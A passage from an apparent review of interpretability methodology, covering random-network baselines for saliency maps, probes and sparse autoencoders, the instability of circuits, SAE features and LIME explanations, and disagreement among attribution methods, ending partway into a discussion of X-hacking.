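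Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and part of the original finding still stands. Every layer of Inception v3 was random in the last of the 17 stages, so trained lower layers can't explain why the guided backpropagation map persisted. The choice of images might explain it, but someone trying to find a fault in the classifier would still learn little from that map. The original result is much less damaging for integrated gradients, because Sundararajan and Taly, whom Binder and colleagues cite, showed that the method passes if the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions.

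### Probes on a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the comparison to language models, using BERT with random weights as the dead salmon. The researchers passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked in the averages for information about whether the sentence was favourable.

They first reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and calculated how strongly each component correlated with sentiment. Some of the correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, so about one in 20 unrelated components should reach that level by chance. They also trained a simple probe on each layer and reported "nontrivial" accuracy on sentences outside its training set.

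The paper treats this demonstration as the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons removes the effect. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those from a random network. Stricter significance thresholds can't remove these, because they aren't coincidences. Random layers scramble the numbers that represent words but don't make different words identical. A sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference even if the network was never trained.

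### Comparing one trained network with many random ones

The remedy in the paper is to replace the comparison with guessing by a comparison with random networks. The researcher creates *B* of them, applies the same method to each and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If a trained network scores above all 20 random networks, *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048. If training made no difference to the score, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would come first by chance once in 21 times. If one random network matches or beats it, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or 0.0099.

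The problem of multiple testing returns if the researcher tests several layers. For the 12 layers of BERT's base version, the simplest correction would require *p* to be at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, for each layer. That requires at least 239 random networks.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each:

- **Sentiment.** They trained probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers, so it may have learned something that this test was too weak to confirm.
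- **Parts of speech.** The probe had to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks, and the advantage was much smaller than the one over a simple baseline that always gives the most common label.
- **Geography.** The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The vectors that represent words at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After random layers, the figure was about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

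The geography task used a different baseline from the other two. The researchers randomised the later layers but kept the trained input vectors, so the comparison measures what the later layers add. To measure how much of the 45% comes from training, they would have had to randomise the input vectors as well.

Random networks also don't show whether a probe succeeds by memorising. A control task tests this by giving the same probe arbitrary answers to learn. For example, the researcher might randomly assign each word in the vocabulary to one of several meaningless categories and keep that assignment throughout. If the probe learns these categories almost as well as it learns parts of speech, it may be memorising words, and its accuracy on parts of speech is then weak evidence that the network organises words by grammar. This resembles the shuffled labels in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment,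 except that the researcher retrains only the probe.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

SAEs can have thousands of features, so researchers often use a second language model to explain and score them. This model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then receives passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the feature. A common score for these judgements runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Researchers call this procedure automated interpretability and have used high scores as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

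Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on two versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, keeping the trained input vectors in one of them. As a control, they used the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with new noise every time the word occurred, so the model received no information about which words were in the text.

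Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were also often similar for trained and random models. In a separate experiment on a billion-parameter model, interpretability scores hardly changed even with very small SAEs that reconstructed the activations much worse.

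The features differed, however. In the random models, they tended to respond to one or a few word fragments. For example, one feature was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It was automatically, and incorrectly, described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different fragments. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different fragments and still fitted their descriptions well.

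So the scores did not reflect a difference that a simple count of words could reveal. An SAE feature for "Stark" may even accurately describe a random network, since such a network passes on information about its input without having learned anything from it. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a structure suited to SAEs, and that random layers preserve or strengthen it. Their experiments with artificial data support both possibilities but leave open which matters more in transformers. They state that their results don't rule out SAEs finding more than this structure in trained models.

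Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more favourable results. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores did distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap is larger in small models. In a study of chess transcripts by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think this may not carry over to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that most words are.

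*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, directly follows up on Heap and colleagues' result by comparing SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did significantly better on most measures that use labelled concepts, especially at identifying a concept from a few features. Their automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher, and the random model's SAEs did better on one measure of how selectively features affect a concept. These measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so differences between models are harder to interpret. Even so, the follow-up supports the narrower reading of Heap and colleagues' result, that a high average score for automated interpretability is poor evidence of learned features.

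### Randomising the autoencoder

A researcher can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. In one baseline they fixed the directions that represent the features at random values, and in another they did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

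| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are less random than a random network, because training still adjusts the rest of the SAE. The third is especially permissive, requiring only that a feature's direction keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The feature can then have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so it can start at random and still learn a good deal. The comparison therefore shows that full training barely improves scores on the usual measures, but it does not show that the trained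 features are no better than random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem using artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features, at least in data of this kind.

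Other measures may do better, and researchers can test them the same way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations on two collections of labelled images. On one existing measure, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. The paper's own proposed measures were among those that clearly separated trained SAEs from both baselines on both collections, so an independent test would be useful.

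A finding can also hold up against this kind of baseline even when its interpretation does not. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning (further training on examples) makes to a language model. The change was 15.9 standard deviations away from normal variation between training runs, and 16.4 when the researchers replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones. They concluded that the change was real but gave no information about the trained SAE's features, and noted that they had tried only one set of random directions.

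### What passing does not prove

A method can depend on a network's weights and still describe the network wrongly. Suppose a saliency method passes the randomisation test, and someone then reverses the sign of all its scores. The similarity between the trained and random maps stays the same, so the reversed method passes too, even though the pixels originally scored as the strongest evidence for an answer are now scored as the strongest evidence against it. The researcher has to change the pixels and observe what the network does to find out which version is faithful.

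If a probe performs better on a trained network than on 100 randomly initialized ones, training made some information easier to read from the activations, but the network may not use that information. Several incompatible explanations of the same network may also all beat the random baseline.

The choice of baseline also limits what a comparison can show. A network with random weights can't do the task, so it is often easy to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other baselines, including randomising only some of the layers and using a network that has completed only part of its training. If a probe for geography did no better on the finished model than on an early checkpoint, it would be detecting something the model learned early in training.

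## Explanations that change with the data sample, the seed or retraining

An explanation of a network is an estimate, like a poll result. It depends on which inputs the researcher picks, any random numbers the explanation method uses, and the random weights from which the network's training began. If any of these had been different, the explanation might have been too. Pollsters report such uncertainty as a margin of error, but according to Méloux and colleagues, researchers who search for circuits seldom report it.

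To measure how much an explanation varies by chance, a researcher fixes every deliberate choice, such as the metric and the threshold, and repeats the analysis, varying only what is left to chance. This can be the sample of inputs, small differences in a single input, or the random seeds used by the explanation method and in training the network. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so two runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers.) If the network and the inputs stay the same, any change in the explanation comes from the method. A retrained network, however, may compute its answers differently, and then a faithful explanation has to change.

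### Measuring overlap

Many explanations are sets, such as the edges (connections between components) in a circuit or the five most important features. Jaccard overlap compares two sets by dividing the number of elements they share by the number that occur in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose two runs each produce a circuit of 10 edges, and 6 of the edges are the same. The two circuits contain 14 different edges in total, so their overlap *J* is 6/14, or 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of edges that each circuit shares with the other, because the total includes the unshared edges from both. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction *s* of their elements, *J* = *s*/(2 − *s*), so an overlap of 0.8 requires the sets to share 89% of their elements.

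Chance agreement between circuits is negligible, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges and two random sets of 10 would almost never share an edge. But the overlap measure is coarse when circuits are small. If two circuits of seven edges differ in a single edge, they share six of eight distinct edges, so their overlap falls to 0.75.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of the Llama model further trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were: IOI; subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun; and "greater-than", where it must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Patching every edge separately is slow, so they mostly used a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. This method averages each edge's score over the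 inputs, and a selection rule then uses the scores to choose the edges that form the circuit.

They then applied the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random with replacement from the original, so in each one some examples occurred several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each new dataset.

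| Model | Task | Mean overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama, instruction-trained | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama | Greater-than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama, instruction-trained | IOI | 0.34 | 69% |
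| Llama, instruction-trained | Greater-than | 0.33 | 21% |

The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement met that minimum, and it was identical every time.

More stable circuits were not necessarily more faithful. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement were fairly stable but usually gave a different answer from the full model. The greater-than circuits agreed with the model much more often but overlapped much less. Méloux and colleagues take the lower overlap in Llama as a sign that circuit methods become less reliable in larger models. That may be true, but the IOI circuits in Llama disagreed with the model on about two-thirds of inputs, so the search had not found a good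 explanation in the first place.

The bootstrap's average overlap of 0.561 may also exaggerate the effect of a new sample. The average was 0.790 when the researchers generated entirely new datasets of the same type, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so 0.561 and 0.790 should be similar. For Llama on IOI, disagreement with the full model was 15% on the new datasets, compared with 66% under the bootstrap. Such a large gap suggests that the experiments differed in some other way too.

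Part of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies from input to input. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects on individual inputs for GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over inputs reduces this variation only slowly. If an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over 100 inputs still has a standard error of 0.10/√100, or 0.01.

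Suppose the selection rule keeps every edge that scores above 0.10. With that standard error, an edge whose true mean is 0.102 will fall below the cut-off in about 42% of samples, while an edge with a true mean of 0.15 almost never will. A circuit could therefore have a stable core of high-scoring edges while the edges near the cut-off change from sample to sample. Jaccard overlap would not reveal this because it counts every edge equally, which Méloux and colleagues list as a limitation. They also note that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

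### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

An SAE's features can change even when the data stay the same, because its training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order and differed only in the seed for their initial weights.

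The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this twice, once with the directions that determine when each feature is active and once with the directions the features contribute to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

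Only 42% of the features were shared, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.27. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose increased the number of Pythia SAEs to nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for automated interpretability. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have proposed a feature for country names in citations.

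Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs gave similar results with two different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller, however, and used a penalty to discourage activity, whereas Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token and set the others to zero. In their comparisons, overlap was higher for designs with a penalty and after longer training, and lower for larger SAEs.

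Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that researchers can achieve high consistency with suitable designs and training, and should make it a priority. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, and matched TopK features from separate runs had an average similarity of about 0.80. This average can't be compared directly with the 42%, which is a share of features. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but 50% would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues had tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent one. Their SAEs were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, which would tend to raise the overlap.

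In their results, more common features were more likely to recur across runs. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.514 across runs, and the most common ones had 0.964. Similar directions also tended to receive similar descriptions. A language model rated the agreement between descriptions at 8.28 out of 10 for the most similar pairs of directions and 1.71 for the least similar.

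Song and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the data determine the features uniquely apart from their order and scale. In artificial data with a known number of features, a TopK SAE of exactly the right size recovered them almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97. When an SAE had 160 features to represent 80 true ones, each true feature still had a close match (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true one, and which of them matched it best varied between runs. Researchers don't know the right size for a real language model, so this guarantee has limited practical use.

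Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger test, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, and compared several designs:

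| SAE design | Active features per token | Share of variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These figures support Song and colleagues' point that the design matters, but not their preference for TopK, which had the most unstable features here. The penalty design was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the penalty design had many rarely active features that matched poorly and lowered its average, which may explain part of the disagreement. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

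Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mattered less to the model. They switched off random sets of features, using four times as many unstable as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. A small average effect doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant, though, since a rarely active feature could matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it.

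As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise either. Different sets of features can cover the same space, just as two surveyors can map the same town using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial features that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the plane, but individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers do not claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

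Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which average interpretability scores had not done. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions.

All these SAE experiments kept the language model fixed, so the differences can't come from the model. A researcher can still use an SAE feature to predict what the model will do, but has little reason to call it the model's own unit of computation if it disappears when the SAE is trained with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore describe SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives similar advice.

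### Sampling noise in LIME

LIME has a simpler source of noise. It fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions on random variations of the input, giving more weight to variations close to the original and keeping only a few features. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) points out that each call generates new variations, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ.

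Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using a model that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 random variations each time, and recorded the five features LIME selected. Only three features appeared in every explanation. In a further 20 runs, the average Jaccard overlap between the top-five lists was 0.59. For the single most important feature, the overlap was 0.61, so 39% of pairs of explanations differed in which feature came first. The same two features always ranked in the top two, but their order sometimes changed.

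The noise was worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of patient records. LIME treated each of 25 measurements at each hour as a separate feature, for a total of 600. For two patients, the top-five lists had average overlaps of 0.26 and 0.18. At 0.18, two explanations of the same prediction typically share only one or two of their five features.

More variations largely cure this. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, tests whether the best candidate feature is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If it isn't, the method increases the number of variations from *n* to

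*n*′ = *n* × (*Z*_α / *Z*_p)²

where *Z*_p is the size of the lead in standard errors and *Z*_α is the lead required. For example, if 1,000 variations give a lead of 0.84 standard errors and the researcher requires 1.645, the formula gives about 3,800. With up to 10,000 variations, the overlap for the tumour model rose from 0.59 to 0.85. With up to 100,000, the overlaps for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78.

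*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports the same pattern for text. On film reviews, slight changes in the number of variations changed the explanations considerably when that number was below about 4,000, and the explanations became more stable as it increased. Using more variations takes longer because LIME spends most of its running time querying the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that users who limit the number of queries to save time make the inconsistency worse.

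Two features may also be equally important, in which case no number of variations will rank them reliably and the accurate result is a tie. A stable explanation can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that a simple model with a few features may approximate their sepsis network poorly, and extra variations would only make LIME return the same poor approximation each time.

### Small changes to the input

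Saliency methods such as the plain gradient use no random sampling, but their maps can change sharply when the image changes slightly. In the best-known demonstration, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), the researchers altered photographs so that the network gave the same label but the saliency map moved to parts of the image that a person would not consider important. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) recounts that this worked for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

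Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in the maps to the network itself, not to the saliency methods. A gradient applies only to one exact point, and it can change sharply between nearby points even in a very small model. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, max(*x*₁, *x*₂). At (0.51, 0.49), the gradient attributes the output entirely to *x*₁, and at (0.49, 0.51), entirely to *x*₂. The output is 0.51 both times, and both explanations are correct because the model depends on a different input at each point. They mislead only if someone takes them as a description of how the model behaves in general.

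Ghorbani and colleagues searched for alterations that would change the map as much as possible, so their results show how bad the problem can get when someone is trying to cause it, not how much maps vary by chance. Accidental differences, such as camera noise, might have much less effect.

### Retraining the network

Retraining makes it harder to find the cause of a change, because the network and the explanation can both vary. A researcher can separate the two by training several networks with different seeds and explaining each one several times. The variance of a feature's score then splits into two parts:

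total variance = average variance within each network + variance between the networks' averages

Suppose a feature's score averages 0.30 in one network and 0.50 in another, and repeated explanations of either network have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance within networks is 0.05², or 0.0025. The two averages are each 0.10 from their midpoint, so the variance between networks is 0.10², or 0.01. The method's noise therefore accounts for 20% of the total variance. Running LIME with more variations of the input would reduce that noise but not the difference between the networks.

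Leventi-Peetz and Östreich retrained two small networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained the first on 2,000 photographs and fixed every random seed they could find, including those for rotating and zooming the images. On any one machine, retraining gave exactly the same weights and GradCAM maps. Training on a different machine gave completely different weights, even with the same seeds. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.9% on one machine and 83.6% on another.

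The maps for a photograph of a chow, a breed of dog, differed between the two machines, but so did the networks' answers. One network recognised the chow with a probability of 88%, and the other called it a cat with a probability of 76%. The second design, a small version of an established classifier called Xception, also got the chow right when trained on one machine and wrong when trained on another. A map that stayed the same while the answer changed from dog to cat would have been suspicious, so the differences between the maps are not evidence against GradCAM.

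The study demonstrates the effect but does not measure it. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich compared the maps by eye for a single test photograph, and they say they did not optimise the networks. A more informative experiment would use many photographs on which the retrained networks agree. If the maps still differed, researchers could cover the highlighted regions and check whether each network's answer changed as its map implied. If all the answers did, the networks would be reaching the same answer in different ways; otherwise, at least one map would be wrong.

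The study also illustrates a drawback of fixing seeds. A fixed seed lets other people reproduce a result exactly, at least on the same hardware, but only by repeating the same random draw. Someone who reran the training ten times with that seed on one machine would get ten identical maps and might conclude that the explanation was very stable.

Variation between networks matters more for some uses of an explanation than for others. A hospital that wants to know why its sepsis model raised an alarm needs a faithful account of that model, even if a retrained model would have relied on other measurements. A medical researcher who wants to learn from the model which measurements give early warning of sepsis has to retrain it with several seeds and check which measurements keep appearing in the explanations.

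## Explanations that depend on the analyst's choices

Two explanations can differ because of chance variation in seeds and samples, but also because the analysts made different decisions. An analyst decides which model to explain, which explanation method to use and which measure of success to report. A full set of these choices is called a specification. Six decisions with three reasonable options each give 3⁶, or 729, specifications, and a paper may report only one.

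An analyst can use this freedom to reach a preferred result, as in *p*-hacking, where a researcher tries several analyses and reports only those that give a statistically significant result. This can happen without any intention to mislead. For example, an analyst who thinks a saliency map looks wrong may suspect a bad setting and adjust it until the map looks sensible. Each step is reasonable, but the analyst has searched for the expected answer, and readers see only the last map.

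Multiverse analysis can expose the problem. Steegen and colleagues defined it in 2016 as repeating an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that the name now covers several similar methods. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes one of them, specification curve analysis, in which the researcher lists the reasonable specifications, plots their results in order, and marks the choices behind each result.

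### Different methods for the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Twenty-four thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

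Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to an invented example in which two methods explain why a model refused a loan. Each method lists four features from most to least important, and a plus sign means that the feature counted towards refusal. The first method lists debt (+), income (−), age (+) and savings (−). The second lists debt (+), income (+), savings (−) and age (+).

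| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 4/4 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Those that have the same position | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those that have the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 |
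| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |

The two explanations agree completely by one measure but only 25% by another, so an analyst can also choose how much disagreement to report.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets: two of personal records, one of news articles and one of photographs. For methods that relied on random samples, they used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so the sampling noise that affects LIME should not explain much of the disagreement. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants.

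Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP scored regions of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

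Some of the agreement in the data on defendants would be expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. Two random lists would share 5 × 5/7, or about 3.6, on average, for an average feature agreement of 0.71. They may be right to suggest that disagreement increases with the number of features, but comparing raw scores across datasets exaggerates the trend because chance agreement is higher when there are fewer features to choose from.

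### How practitioners settle disagreements

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and industry pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw some disagreement, the researchers asked them which explanation they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0%.

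Participants gave three main kinds of reason for their preferences. In 33% of cases, they preferred a method for its theory, its stability or how recently it was published. In 32%, they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Relying on intuition is the most worrying of these because it can lead analysts to discard accurate explanations that look odd.

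Of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their daily work, 86% described an arbitrary rule for resolving them, such as a favourite method, or had no way to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) said only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics", which suits a sample of this size better.

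Analysts can measure faithfulness to decide between conflicting explanations, but they must then choose a metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that researchers have proposed so many metrics that users still don't know how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This produces a different model to explain, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

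### Why the methods disagree

Many disagreements between explanation methods arise because they calculate different things. Suppose a model scores the risk of lending to someone as 2 × missed payments + 1 × existing loans, and an applicant has one missed payment and five loans. The average applicant also has five loans but no missed payments.

| Method | Missed payments | Existing loans |
|---|---|---|
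| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the average applicant | 2 | 0 |

The gradient gives the effect of one more missed payment or one more loan. Gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and no loans, so it ranks loans first. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant has a typical number of loans, so loans get no attribution. All three rows are correct. Their differences help explain why Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

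*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists five choices behind these methods: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which variations count as nearby, and which quantity to pass back through the network. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense without specifying these choices. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how a method hides features and treats the combined effects of several features.

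Two analysts can disagree even if they both use SHAP. Suppose a model uses only income, but an applicant's postcode perfectly predicts income. The applicant's high income raises the score 10 points above the average. One version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with values from other people, regardless of the remaining features, and gives income 10 points and postcode 0. Another version fills in the missing feature with values that fit the remaining ones. Knowing either feature is then as good as knowing both, so each gets 5 points. A lender accused of discriminating by postcode could defend either calculation, but would have reason to prefer the first because it gives postcode no points.

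So methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. But the data scientists in the interviews treated the outputs as competing answers to the question of which features mattered most. Readers will probably do the same if the analyst doesn't say what the method calculated.

Analysts can also choose among methods for producing counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed a decision, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) reports that these methods disagreed so much that a malicious user could include or leave out whichever features they wanted in an explanation.

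### Choosing a model for its explanation

The analyst usually chooses the model as well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the cases where two models made the same prediction, they differed in at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. In one example based on census records, a simple statistical model and a more complex one made the same prediction, but the person's sex was among the top three features only for the simple model. A fairness audit would raise concerns about that model and not the other.

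Models that perform about equally well on a task form its Rashomon set. Two models in this set can have different explanations without either explanation being wrong, since the models may rely on different features. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied how an analyst could exploit this by choosing a model for the explanation it gives. For example, a company might want to show that its decisions did not depend on a protected characteristic.

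They define two sets of models. *R* contains every model the analyst has trained that is at least as accurate as some baseline *b*. *C* contains every model that gives the wanted explanation, for instance one in which a particular feature is not among the top three:

*R* = {*m* : accuracy(*m*) ≥ *b*}, *C* = {*m* : rank of the feature in *m* > 3}

The analyst then reports a model from the intersection, *R* ∩ *C*. Suppose 40 of 100 trained models beat the baseline, and the feature ranks outside the top three in 6 of those 40. The analyst can publish one of the 6 and truthfully describe it as more accurate than the baseline. Readers won't learn that the feature ranked in the top three in the other 34.

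#### Picking afterwards

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their baseline was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with default settings. For one hour per dataset, they ran software that automatically tried different models and ways of preparing the data, optimizing only for accuracy. They then used SHAP to check whether the baseline's most important feature had dropped out of the top three in the more accurate models.

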